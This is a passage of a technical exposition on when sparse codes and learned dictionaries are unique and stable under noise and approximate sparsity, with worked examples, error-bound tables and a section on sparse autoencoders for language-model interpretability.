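# Stability of sparse codes and learned dictionaries under noise and approximate sparsity

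## What does it mean for a sparse representation to be stable?

Sparse coding describes each data vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called *atoms*, from a large set called a *dictionary*. The list of weights is the data vector's *code*. The idea has roots in neuroscience, as a hypothesis about how the brain represents images, and in signal processing, where engineers wanted short descriptions of signals. Often an algorithm learns the dictionary from the data together with the codes.

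Different algorithms, trained on different collections of natural images, learn much the same atoms, which are small oriented stripe patterns resembling the filters neuroscientists estimate from cells in the visual cortex. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, take this agreement as a hint that the atoms may reflect the data and not the algorithm. This idea needs theoretical support, because a sparse description can fail to be unique, and one that is unique for error-free data can still change drastically when the data contain small errors. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, note that finding sparse representations must in general be unstable under noise, but show that stable recovery is possible when the code is sparse enough and the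 dictionary has a favourable structure.

### The model on a small example

The model is x = Dz + e, where x is a data vector with n entries and D is the dictionary, an n × m matrix with m > n. Each column of D, called an atom, has length one. The code z has m entries, most of them zero, and e is noise of length at most ε. The *support* of a code is the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients, and a code is *k-sparse* if its support has at most k members. A dataset contains N such vectors, which share the same D but each have their own code and noise.

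In an example with n = 2 and m = 3, the atoms are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The vector x = (1.2, 1.6) equals 2d₃, so (0, 0, 2) is a 1-sparse code for x, with support {3}. But x also equals 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂, which gives the code (1.2, 1.6, 0). Because there are three unknown coefficients and only two equations, (1.2 − 0.6t, 1.6 − 0.8t, t) is a code for x for every number t, but only t = 2 makes it 1-sparse.

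Donoho and Elad (2003) point out in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* that finding the sparsest code requires a search over possible supports, which is a combinatorial problem in general. The sparsest code is also not always unique. For example, the codes (1, 1, 0), (0.25, 0, 1.25) and (0, −1/3, 5/3) each use two atoms and reproduce x = (1, 1) exactly. Even with no noise and a fully known dictionary, we cannot tell from x which pair of atoms produced it.

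### Uniqueness without noise

Two k-sparse codes differ in at most 2k entries, so two different codes can never produce the same data vector if every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent. This requirement is called the *spark condition*. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, so the condition holds when the spark is greater than 2k. In the small example, any two atoms are independent but all three together are not, so the spark is 3. Codes are therefore unique with one active atom but not with two.

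Uniqueness is a much stronger claim when the dictionary is also unknown, but it follows from a similar hypothesis. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that D meets the spark condition and that the data contain enough different codes on every possible support. They prove that any dictionary of m atoms that reproduces all the samples exactly with k-sparse codes must then be D, apart from the order and scale of its atoms. The theorem puts no further condition on the other dictionary, so it applies whichever algorithm found it.

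The case k = 1 shows why this is plausible. Suppose every sample is a multiple of one atom and every atom is used. Another dictionary can then reproduce the data only if it has a column parallel to each true atom. No column can be parallel to two true atoms, because those atoms would then be parallel to each other, which the spark condition rules out. So the m columns of the other dictionary match the m true atoms one to one. For larger k, the proof uses k-dimensional subspaces instead of lines. With enough samples on one true support, at least k of them must also share a support in the other dictionary, so the two supports must span the same subspace. A combinatorial lemma then shows that if the subspaces match, the atoms do too.

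"Enough samples" is a demanding requirement. Hillar and Sommer construct k·C(m,k)² codes that suffice for every dictionary meeting the spark condition, where C(m,k) is the number of possible supports of size k. If D is fixed first, k + 1 random codes on each support suffice with probability one. For m = 10 atoms and k = 2, the two counts are 4,050 and 135, and both grow very fast with m and k.

No amount of data can determine the order or scale of a dictionary's atoms. Swapping two columns of D and the matching entries of every code leaves each product Dz unchanged. So does multiplying an atom by 5 and dividing its coefficients by 5, or flipping the sign of both. In general, Dz = (DΛ⁻¹Pᵀ)(PΛz) for any permutation matrix P and any invertible diagonal matrix Λ. Requiring atoms to have length one fixes their scale up to sign. The remaining ambiguity in order and sign is harmless for most purposes,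 since it changes neither the line along which an atom points nor the set of samples that use it. However, any comparison of two dictionaries has to begin by pairing up their atoms.

### Stability of the code and of the dictionary

Stability is the version of uniqueness that survives imperfect data. For a known dictionary, the code is stable if there is a constant C such that every k-sparse code ẑ that fits the data to within ε, meaning ‖x − Dẑ‖ ≤ ε, also satisfies ‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ Cε. For a learned dictionary, the claim concerns every D̂ whose k-sparse codes fit all N samples to within ε. The dictionary is stable if, after one matches order, sign and scale, each atom of D̂ lies within a constant times ε of its partner in D. (Garfinkle and Hillar's formal definition asks for accuracy in the atoms and in the codes together.)

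Whether a stability bound is useful in practice depends on its constants. If the spark condition holds, some finite C exists for the code, since a dictionary that sends no 2k-sparse vector to zero cannot shrink such vectors by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose C = 1,000, the noise has length 0.01 and the code has length 2. The inequality then allows an error of 10, five times the length of the code, so the bound is *vacuous*, meaning correct but too loose to be useful.

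A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Two people could agree on every atom and still disagree about which atoms are present in a given vector, as x = (1, 1) in the three-atom example shows. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove a general version of this. They construct a dictionary for which, given any continuous rule that assigns k-sparse codes, another rule reconstructs the data equally well but activates different atoms on a set of inputs with positive probability.

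The definitions above measure distance from a true D and z, which are known only in synthetic experiments. Nelson and colleagues define stability without a ground truth, requiring two independent training runs on unlimited data to give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to reordering and sign changes. Disagreement between runs counts against stability under either definition, because at most one of two incompatible results can be near the truth. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both runs can make the same mistake.

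### Noise, tails and wrong dictionaries

Real data depart from the ideal model in several ways, and a bound that covers one of them need not cover the others.

The worst-case theory assumes only that the measurement noise, a vector e, has length at most ε. It assumes no relation between e and the atoms or the code, so an adversary could choose the direction of e.

A tail causes a different kind of error, because its contribution to x is a combination of the dictionary's atoms. Suppose a code has four coefficients equal to 1 and a hundred equal to 0.01. It is not 4-sparse, but a 4-sparse code approximates it well, so it is usually called *compressible*. The tail is the hundred small coefficients. Its length is 0.1, but the absolute values of its entries add up to 1, and a bound can depend on these two numbers in different ways. Its contribution to x has length about 0.1 if the hundred atoms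 are nearly orthogonal, and as much as 1 if they all point nearly the same way. One can always add this contribution to e and treat it as noise, but that ignores what one knows about it. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (Pfander, Rauhut and Tanner, 2008) restates a bound by Candès, Romberg and Tao that has separate terms for the noise and the tail.

If D generated the data but one decodes with an inaccurate dictionary D̂, then x = D̂z + (D − D̂)z + e, and the term (D − D̂)z acts as noise whose size depends on the code z. If each atom is off by at most 0.05 and the active coefficients are 3 and 4, this extra error can reach 0.05 × 7 = 0.35, and it doubles when the coefficients double. Unlike noise of fixed size, it therefore does not shrink relative to the signal as the signal grows. In Garfinkle and Hillar's bound for recovered codes, the error is proportional to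 1 + C₁‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The 1 comes from the misfit to the data, and C₁‖z‖₁ comes from the error in the atoms.

For a single vector x with fit D̂ẑ, the residual x − D̂ẑ combines dictionary error, the tail of small coefficients, and noise. These sources can be separated, if at all, only by comparing many samples, because dictionary error varies with the coefficients, the tail lies along the directions of the atoms, and noise may have neither property.

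### Three measures of a dictionary

How large the constants are depends on how close the atoms come to imitating one another. Three quantities measure this.

The *coherence* μ is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. For atoms of length one, it ranges from 0, when all are orthogonal, to 1, when two are parallel or opposite. In the three-atom example, the inner products are 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so μ = 0.8. Coherence is easy to compute, since it needs only the m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and it gives simple guarantees. Pfander and colleagues recall that if (2k − 1)μ < 1, minimising the sum of the absolute coefficients recovers every k-sparse code exactly from noise-free data. With μ = 0.1, this covers codes with up to five active atoms. However, coherence describes only the worst pair, not how larger groups of atoms combine.

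The *restricted isometry constant* δ_k describes groups. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, define it as the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_k)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖z‖²

holds for every k-sparse z. It is the largest fraction by which the dictionary can shrink or stretch the squared length of such a code. If δ_2k < 1, every k-sparse code is unique: the difference of two codes for the same x is a 2k-sparse vector that D sends to zero, and the left-hand inequality allows that only for the zero vector.

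For unit atoms, δ₂ equals μ. For larger groups, coherence gives only the upper bound δ_k ≤ (k − 1)μ, which assumes that all the overlaps reinforce one another. When μ = 0.1, this bound reaches 1 at k = 11 and is uninformative from there on, though the true δ_k may be much smaller. Computing the true value is hard because it requires examining every support. Garfinkle and Hillar note that even deciding whether a matrix meets the spark condition is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Nelson and colleagues avoid this problem by checking only the combinations of atoms that occur in the data, so their guarantee holds only for that data distribution.

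The *smallest singular value over sparse supports*, σ_s, is the minimum of ‖Dv‖/‖v‖ over all nonzero s-sparse vectors v. It measures the most that D can shrink such a vector, and σ_s² is at least 1 − δ_s. It keeps only the lower bound from the restricted isometry condition, which is the half that matters for telling codes apart. When noise in the data causes a change in the code that involves at most s atoms, the code moves by at most 1/σ_s times the length of the noise. Garfinkle and Hillar use σ_s divided by the square root of the support size.

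The difference from δ can be large. For three unit atoms with pairwise inner products of 0.6, the matrix of inner products has eigenvalues 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so δ₃ = 1.2, and any theorem that requires δ₃ < 1 does not apply. But σ₃ = √0.4, about 0.63, so noise in the data grows by a factor of at most 1.6 in the code. δ₃ is large because the atoms stretch some codes a great deal, which does not make the codes less stable.

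### Two nearly parallel atoms

Two unit atoms with inner product 0.99, such as d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.99, 0.141), are about 8 degrees apart. Their Gram matrix has eigenvalues 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 and 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the smallest singular value of the matrix with columns d₁ and d₂ is √0.01 = 0.1.

Suppose the true code is (1, 1), so that the clean data vector is d₁ + d₂, with length about 2. Noise changes the code most when it lies along d₁ − d₂, which is only 0.141 long although its code, (1, −1), has length 1.41. Noise of length 0.1 in that direction equals 0.707(d₁ − d₂), so the noisy vector is exactly 1.707d₁ + 0.293d₂. The code has therefore moved by (0.707, −0.707), a distance of 1, which is 71% of the true code's length, while the noise is about 5% of the clean data vector's length.

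The same amount of noise along d₁ + d₂ would have moved the code by only 0.07. The data determine the total of the two coefficients well, but not how it is split between the atoms. The total stays at 2 under noise along d₁ − d₂ and rises only to about 2.1 under noise along d₁ + d₂. The wrong code also reproduces the noisy vector perfectly, so a small reconstruction error does not show that the code is accurate. If the inner product were 0.5, the smallest singular value would be 0.71 and noise of length 0.1 could move the code by at most 0.14.

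### Sparse autoencoders as dictionary learners

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to reconstruct vectors from sparse codes. Researchers mostly use SAEs on the activations of language models, the vectors such a model computes at each layer. The decoder multiplies the code by a matrix, whose columns serve as the dictionary, and adds a constant vector. Classical methods solve for a separate code for each data vector, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* does not scale to modern language models. An SAE's encoder instead predicts the code, typically with one matrix multiplication and a rule that sets most entries to zero, such as keeping the k largest. This is fast, but it can miss the best code even when the dictionary is right. Nelson and colleagues, for example, train SAEs with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 on 768-dimensional activations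 of Pythia-160M, a small language model. People interpret the atoms as concepts and strengthen or suppress single atoms to steer the model's behaviour. If the data do not determine the atoms, these concepts may depend as much on the random initialization of training as on the language model. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition and not as the true features. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) recounts a result that for an ideal SAE, exact k-sparsity and zero reconstruction error together imply the spark condition, which makes the features unique up to order and scale. Trained SAEs leave some reconstruction error, so a similar guarantee for them has to come from a stability bound.

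## How far can noise move the code when the dictionary is known?

Suppose we know D exactly and the true code z has at most k active atoms, so the noise e is the only source of error. How far a decoded code ẑ can lie from z depends partly on the data, because several sparse codes may fit the same noisy vector. It also depends on the algorithm, because finding the sparsest fit takes a combinatorial search and faster methods need stronger conditions on the dictionary.

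### Two sparse codes that fit the same vector

Let z and ẑ both be k-sparse and both fit x to within ε. The vectors Dz and Dẑ each lie within ε of x, so they are at most 2ε apart. The difference ẑ − z has at most 2k nonzero entries, and σ_2k is the most that D can shrink such a vector. Therefore

σ_2k ‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ ‖D(ẑ − z)‖ ≤ 2ε, and so ‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ 2ε/σ_2k.

If the decoder allows a misfit of η instead of ε, then ε + η replaces 2ε. The argument holds regardless of how ẑ was found.

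The three-atom dictionary d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) attains the bound. For k = 1 the worst pair is d₂ and d₃, with inner product 0.8, so σ₂ = √0.2 ≈ 0.447 and noise of length 0.1 can move the code by up to 0.447. The vectors 0.316d₂ and 0.316d₃ are 0.2 apart, so each is 0.1 from their midpoint x, but their codes differ by 0.447. Any code a decoder returns for x is therefore at least 0.22 away from one of these two codes.

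In this worst case, the code is shorter than the error. For a longer code such as 2d₃, no multiple of d₁ or d₂ is close to the data, so a 1-sparse fit has to use d₃ and its error is at most 0.2.

In *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations*, Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2010) proved the bound to show that every sparse code the spark condition makes unique is also stable. Earlier theorems established stability only for much sparser codes. Their example is a dictionary of 1,000 atoms in 500 dimensions, made of two orthonormal bases with coherence 1/√500 ≈ 0.045. If every set of 500 atoms is linearly independent, codes with up to 250 active atoms are unique, but the older theorem guarantees stability only up to 11. The new bound guarantees it up to 250. The bound is tighter for sparser codes because σ_2k never increases as k grows.

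At k = 250 in the example, however, the constant depends on the worst of roughly 10²⁹⁹ sets of 500 atoms, and the theorem gives no upper bound on it.

### A constant that coherence controls

Donoho and colleagues had earlier obtained a less general bound that is easy to evaluate. Because δ_s ≤ (s − 1)μ, σ_s² is at least 1 − (s − 1)μ. With s = 2k, the basic bound becomes

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − (2k − 1)μ), provided that k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

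They stated this bound for the sparsest code that fits x to within the tolerance. For μ = 0.05 and k = 5, the square root is √0.55 and the error is at most 2.7ε. At k = 10 the error is at most 8.9ε, and at k = 11 the condition fails.

### Replacing the search with ℓ1 minimisation

ℓ1 minimisation avoids the search over supports. Among all codes that fit x to within ε, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, ‖ẑ‖₁. This is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle at large scale. But its solution need not be k-sparse, so ẑ − z may have many more than 2k nonzero entries, and D sends some vectors of that kind to zero.

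The sparsest code and the ℓ1 solution can be far apart even without noise. Tseng (2009), in *Further results on stable recovery of sparse overcomplete representations*, constructs a dictionary in which all atoms but one are orthogonal. In three dimensions, take the coordinate vectors e₁, e₂, e₃ and a fourth atom d₄ ≈ (−0.999, 0.031, 0.031), which is almost opposite to e₁. The vector x = (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) equals 10e₁ + 9.71d₄, and this is its sparsest code. ℓ1 minimisation instead returns 0.3 on each coordinate vector, because those coefficients add up to 0.9, while those of the sparsest code add up to 19.7. The distance between the two codes grows without limit as the coherence approaches 1.

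With low enough coherence this cannot happen. The 2006 theorem of Donoho and colleagues, which Weaver and Saito (2019) restate in *The Use of Mutual Coherence to Prove ℓ1/ℓ0-Equivalence in Classification Problems*, requires (4k − 1)μ < 1 and then gives

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − (4k − 1)μ).

When μ = 0.05 and k = 5, √(1 − (4k − 1)μ) = √0.05, so the error is at most about 8.9ε. At k = 6, the guarantee no longer applies because (4k − 1)μ = 1.15, which is greater than 1.

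The proof fails at k = 6, but the method may still work. Cai, Wang and Xu (2010) showed in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Signals and an Oracle Inequality* that the noise-free condition (2k − 1)μ < 1 is also sufficient with noise. Li and Chen (2018) write out the constant in *Signal Recovery under Mutual Incoherence Property and Oracle Inequalities*. For exactly sparse codes, it is 2√2·√(1 + (k − 1)μ)/(1 − (2k − 1)μ). The table gives the permitted error for μ = 0.05, in multiples of ε.

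| Active atoms k | Sparsest fit | ℓ1, if (4k − 1)μ < 1 | ℓ1, if (2k − 1)μ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 3.0 | no guarantee | 7.0 |
| 10 | 8.9 | no guarantee | 68 |
| 11 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The older theorem gives the smaller error up to k = 4. Its bound then goes to infinity as (4k − 1)μ approaches 1, although the decoder's behavior does not change there. Tseng had already found a bound that stays finite at that point. His version also covers a tolerance smaller than the noise, a case Donoho and colleagues had left open.

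No theorem that uses coherence alone can relax the condition (2k − 1)μ < 1. Four unit-length atoms d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄ pointing to the corners of a regular tetrahedron have pairwise inner products of −1/3, so μ = 1/3, which equals 1/(2k − 1) for k = 2. The atoms add up to zero, so d₁ + d₂ = −d₃ − d₄. The data vector d₁ + d₂ therefore has two 2-sparse codes with no atom in common, and no algorithm can tell which of them produced it.

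### Why ℓ1 minimisation is stable

The proof shows that the error h = ẑ − z lies mostly on S, the support of z, and that D cannot shrink such a vector by much.

The true code fits x to within ε, so it was available to the minimiser, and therefore ‖ẑ‖₁ ≤ ‖z‖₁. Outside S the true code is zero, so every error there adds its full absolute value to ‖ẑ‖₁. Inside S, errors can reduce the sum by at most ‖h_S‖₁, where h_S keeps only the entries of h in S. The sum has not grown, so

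‖h outside S‖₁ ≤ ‖h_S‖₁.

The k true atoms therefore account for at least half of the error, measured as a sum of absolute values. If the code is only approximately sparse, the right-hand side has an extra term for the tail. As before, ‖Dh‖ ≤ 2ε, because both codes fit x to within ε.

Now let T be the positions of the k largest entries of h. The inequality also holds with T in place of S, because T captures at least as much of h as S does. Consider the inner product of Dh with Dh_T. Its main part, ‖Dh_T‖², is at least (1 − (k − 1)μ)‖h_T‖². The entries outside T can cancel at most μ‖h_T‖₁‖h outside T‖₁ of that, which is at most kμ‖h_T‖² by the inequality above. So the inner product is at least (1 − (2k − 1)μ)‖h_T‖². It is also at most ‖Dh‖‖Dh_T‖, and hence at most 2ε√(1 + (k − 1)μ)‖h_T‖. Dividing by ‖h_T‖ gives

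‖h_T‖ ≤ 2ε√(1 + (k − 1)μ)/(1 − (2k − 1)μ).

No entry outside T is larger in absolute value than any entry inside, and the absolute values outside T sum to no more than those inside. The entries outside T therefore have Euclidean norm at most ‖h_T‖, so the norm of the whole error is at most √2‖h_T‖. Li and Chen state the same constant.

### Restricted isometry conditions

This proof uses coherence only to limit how much atoms overlap, and the restricted isometry constant δ_2k can limit the overlap within whole groups of atoms. For the sparsest fit, substituting σ_2k² ≥ 1 − δ_2k into the basic bound gives 2ε/√(1 − δ_2k). *Upper Bounds on the Error of Sparse Vector and Low-Rank Matrix Recovery* (2015) contains the same noise term, and the only condition is δ_2k < 1.

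Candès, Romberg and Tao proved in 2006 that ℓ1 minimisation is stable when δ_3k + 3δ_4k < 2. Candès replaced this condition in 2008 with the simpler δ_2k < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. His proof sorts the entries of h outside S by size and cuts them into blocks of k. Every entry in a block is no larger than the average entry of the previous block, so the lengths of the later blocks add up to at most ‖h_S‖. Restricted isometry then limits how much those blocks can cancel the image of the leading 2k entries. The cancelled fraction is at most √2·δ_2k/(1 − δ_2k), and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes in its version of the proof that this bound is below 1 exactly when δ_2k < √2 − 1. With noise, the proof bounds the error by 4√(1 + δ_2k)/(1 − (1 + √2)δ_2k) times ε.

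Several papers then raised the threshold in small steps, until Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, reached the best possible value, δ_2k < 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. Instead of cutting h into blocks, they write the part of h outside the support as a weighted average of sparse vectors, and restricted isometry applies to each of these directly. For noise and tolerance both equal to ε, their constant is 2√(2(1 + δ_2k))/(1 − √2·δ_2k). The next table compares the permitted errors, again in multiples of ε.

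| δ_2k | Sparsest fit | ℓ1, Candès's argument | ℓ1, Cai and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 138 | 7.7 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | no guarantee | 24 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | no guarantee | 367 |

At δ_2k = 0.4, the two ℓ1 constants apply to the same decoder and dictionary, yet one is 18 times the other. A large constant may therefore reflect a weak proof rather than an unstable code.

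The threshold of 0.707, by contrast, is a limit of ℓ1 minimisation itself. Cai and Zhang show that, for large enough k, some dictionaries with δ_2k only slightly above it have a k-sparse code that ℓ1 minimisation does not recover even from noise-free data. With noise, the ℓ1 solution does not approach the true code as the noise shrinks to zero, whatever constraint set is used. Their theorem guarantees such a dictionary with δ_2k below 0.75 for every k ≥ 117. The sparsest fit on that dictionary is still accurate to within 4ε, so the data determine the code to that accuracy even though ℓ1 minimisation fails to find it.

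Restricted isometry helps only when δ_2k is much smaller than coherence implies. With μ = 0.05, coherence guarantees only δ_2k ≤ 0.05(2k − 1), which stays below 0.707 up to k = 7, while the direct coherence theorem holds up to k = 10. Restricted isometry does better for random dictionaries. Pfander and colleagues note that coherence is of order 1/√n for many dictionaries, so guarantees based on it cover only about √n active atoms. For matrices with random Gaussian or ±1 entries, they recall that, with high probability, ℓ1 minimisation recovers codes whose number of active atoms is proportional to n, up to a logarithmic factor. For a dictionary not drawn at random, δ_2k is usually too hard to compute, so Weaver and Saito use coherence instead.

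### Greedy and penalised decoding

Orthogonal matching pursuit builds the support one atom at a time. It adds the atom with the largest inner product with the current residual in absolute value, refits all chosen coefficients by least squares, and stops when the residual's norm is at most ε. Donoho and colleagues show that it picks exactly the true atoms if every active coefficient is at least 2ε/(1 − (2k − 1)μ) in size. The coefficients then come from a least-squares fit on those k atoms, and their error is at most ε/√(1 − (k − 1)μ). For μ = 0.05 and k = 5, the active coefficients must be at least about 3.6ε in size, and the error is then at most about 1.1ε. This bound is far better than the ℓ1 bound, which holds for noise of any size, but it requires noise that is weak relative to the smallest active coefficient.

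In practice many people solve a penalised problem, often called the Lasso, which minimises ½‖x − Dẑ‖² + λ‖ẑ‖₁ and does not need a noise level as a hard constraint. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantee of Regularized ℓ1-Norm Minimization and Beyond*, prove that this version is also stable when (2k − 1)μ < 1. With λ = ε, μ = 0.05 and k = 5, their constant is about 52, compared with 5.6 for the constrained problem. Li and Chen's different bound for the Lasso has μ in the denominator, so it grows without limit as the atoms become orthogonal. This growth must be an artefact of the proof, because orthogonal atoms are the easiest case.

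### How loose the bounds are

Donoho and colleagues call their bounds very loose and tested them by simulation. Their dictionary combined the standard basis with a Hadamard basis, whose vectors have entries of equal size and varying sign. They drew random codes with one, two or three active atoms, added Gaussian noise rescaled to a chosen length, and ran 1,000 trials for each combination of noise level and sparsity. The error of ℓ1 minimisation grew in proportion to the noise, as the theorem predicts, but stayed far below the bound. Matching pursuit did slightly worse but was also stable, even though they did not enforce the required minimum coefficient size.

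Weaver and Saito studied dictionaries for which the coherence theorems give no guarantee. The atoms were training samples for a classifier, and samples from the same class closely resemble each other. On randomly generated data designed to mimic face images, ℓ1 minimisation could still find the sparsest code, as long as the classes were well separated. Both experiments draw codes at random, so they describe typical behaviour and would probably miss the rare combinations of code and noise that determine the worst-case constants.

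### Random noise

All the bounds so far allow for noise that lies entirely in the direction where D is weakest, but random noise spreads over all directions. If the n entries of e are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation σ (no subscript, unlike the singular values), then e has length about σ√n, but its component along any fixed direction is only about σ. In 1,000 dimensions, that component is about 3% of the length.

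A bounded-noise theorem can still apply to Gaussian noise, because the noise stays inside a suitable bounded set with high probability. *On Recovery of Sparse Signals via ℓ1 Minimization* (Cai, Xu and Zhang, 2008) treats bounded and Gaussian noise together. The tightness of the error bound depends on the set. Cai and Zhang use the fact that ‖e‖ is at most σ√(n + 2√(n log n)) with probability at least 1 − 1/n. Substituting this value for ε gives an error bound that grows like σ√n, even if only five atoms are active.

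Candès and Tao's Dantzig selector instead requires the inner product of the residual x − Dẑ with every atom to be at most λ in absolute value, and minimises ‖ẑ‖₁ over the codes that meet this constraint. Each atom has length one, so its inner product with the noise has standard deviation σ, and the largest of the m inner products rarely exceeds σ√(2 log m) in absolute value. With λ at that level, the true code satisfies the constraint with high probability.

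The stability proof then goes through with one change. The inner product of Dh with Dh_T is now a sum of k terms, each an entry of h times an inner product of at most 2λ, so it is at most 2λ√k‖h_T‖. The error bound becomes

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ 4σ√(k log m)/(1 − (2k − 1)μ).

The bound no longer depends on the dimension n, and it depends on the number of atoms m only through its logarithm. For n = 1,000, m = 4,000, μ = 0.05 and k = 5, it is 47σ, and Li and Chen's theorem guarantees that it holds with a probability of at least 90%. The bound based on the length of the noise is 192σ. With 100 times as many dimensions and atoms and the same μ and k, the two bounds are 58σ and about 1,800σ.

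This scaling with k and σ cannot be improved, except possibly for the logarithm. Li and Chen show that for any estimator, some k-sparse code has an expected squared error of at least kσ²/(1 + (k − 1)μ). In the example, this lower bound corresponds to a typical error of about 2σ, so the constant in the upper bound may be more than 20 times too large. For the penalised problem, Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad derived coherence guarantees under random noise in 2010, and Wang and colleagues report that these are stronger than the guarantees implied by earlier work by Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov.

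A refined bound by Cai and Zhang accounts for the size of the coefficients. They show that the squared error of the Dantzig selector is at most a constant times log m times the sum of min(z_i², σ²) over all coefficients. An active coefficient much smaller than the noise then adds only its own square to the sum, which is the squared error from setting it to zero. If three active coefficients equal 10σ and the other two equal 0.1σ, the sum is 3.02σ² instead of 5σ². Statisticians call such a result an *oracle inequality* because it compares the method with an ideal one that uses advance knowledge of which coefficients are worth estimating.

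The advantage of random noise depends on the noise not aligning with any atom. If e points along an atom, its inner product with that atom equals its length, and λ has to be as large as ε. For μ = 0.05 and k = 5, the Dantzig selector's bound is then 11.5ε, about twice the 5.6ε bound for ordinary ℓ1 minimisation. The error from neglecting small coefficients is a combination of atoms, so the σ√(k log m) rate does not automatically apply to it.

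## What happens when the code is only approximately sparse?

Real codes are seldom exactly k-sparse. Let z = z_S + t, where z_S holds the k largest coefficients and t, the tail, holds the rest. If we count Dt as part of the noise, every guarantee for exactly sparse codes applies to z_S. *Flavors of Compressive Sensing* uses this to argue that a decoder that tolerates noise also tolerates a tail. But the length of Dt depends on the dictionary as well as the code.

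A bound stated in terms of the code alone starts from the *best k-term error*, the distance from z to the nearest k-sparse code. Keeping the k largest coefficients is the best choice whether one measures distance by the sum of absolute values or by Euclidean length, so the best k-term error is ‖t‖₁ in the first case and ‖t‖ in the second. For ℓ1 minimisation with tolerance ε, Foucart and Rauhut (2012) prove in *A Mathematical Introduction to Compressive Sensing* that

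‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ A‖t‖₁/√k + Bε,

where A and B depend on the dictionary and on k. The decoder itself never uses k. The bound therefore holds for every k at which the dictionary is good enough, and one may choose the k that makes the right-hand side smallest.

### Where the √k comes from

Let h = ẑ − z be the error. As with exactly sparse codes, the true code was available to the minimiser, so ‖ẑ‖₁ ≤ ‖z‖₁. An error outside S no longer has to increase the sum, however, because it may cancel a tail coefficient. Setting a coefficient of 0.01 to zero is an error of 0.01 that lowers the sum by 0.01, where the earlier argument counted on a rise of 0.01. Each tail coefficient therefore enters twice:

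‖h outside S‖₁ ≤ ‖h_S‖₁ + 2‖t‖₁.

With a suitable condition on D and no noise, this limits ‖h‖₁ to a multiple of ‖t‖₁. The √k comes from converting that sum into a Euclidean length. Each entry of h outside the k largest has magnitude at most ‖h‖₁/k, since k other entries are at least as big. The squares of these smaller entries add up to at most (‖h‖₁/k)·‖h‖₁, so their Euclidean length is at most ‖h‖₁/√k. The condition on D has to bound the k largest entries.

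### The null space property

Two codes give the same noise-free data exactly when their difference v satisfies Dv = 0. The set of all such v is the *null space* of D, and whether ℓ1 minimisation works on noise-free data depends on nothing else. A dictionary has the *null space property* of order k if every nonzero v in the null space and every set S of k atoms satisfy

‖v_S‖₁ < ‖v outside S‖₁.

A dictionary D has the null space property of order k if, for every nonzero vector v with Dv = 0, the k entries of v largest in absolute value make up less than half of its total absolute value. Foucart and Rauhut show that ℓ1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse code from noise-free data if and only if D has this property.

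To see that the property is necessary, take any nonzero v in the null space. Since Dv = 0, the codes v_S and −(v outside S) produce the same data. The first is k-sparse, so if ℓ1 minimisation always recovers k-sparse codes, the first must have the smaller sum, which is the inequality above. For sufficiency, let z have support in S, let z′ be another code for the same data, and put v = z − z′. Then

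‖z‖₁ ≤ ‖v_S‖₁ + ‖z′_S‖₁ < ‖v outside S‖₁ + ‖z′_S‖₁ = ‖z′‖₁.

The last step holds because z is zero outside S, so v and z′ have the same absolute values there. So the true code has the smallest sum.

In the earlier three-atom dictionary, d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, so the null space consists of the multiples of (0.6, 0.8, −1). In absolute value, the largest entry is 1 and the other two add up to 1.4, so the property holds for k = 1. The two largest add up to 1.8, which exceeds the remaining entry, 0.6, so the property fails for k = 2.

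Gribonval and Nielsen (2003) had already used this condition in *Highly sparse representations from dictionaries are unique*, with an example where it holds for much larger k than the coherence bound does. Their dictionary is an orthonormal basis of n atoms plus one atom equal to the sum of the others divided by √n. Up to scale, the only null vector has n entries of size 1 and one of size √n. For n = 100, the sizes sum to 110 and the k largest sum to 9 + k, which is less than half the total for every k up to 45, so the condition holds for those k. The coherence μ is 0.1, so (2k − 1)μ < 1 holds only for k ≤ 5.

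### The stable and robust forms

The plain property covers exactly sparse codes and noise-free data. To cover a tail, Foucart and Rauhut ask for a margin: ‖v_S‖₁ ≤ ρ‖v outside S‖₁ for every v in the null space, with some ρ < 1. This *stable* form gives, without noise,

‖ẑ − z‖₁ ≤ 2(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) · ‖t‖₁.

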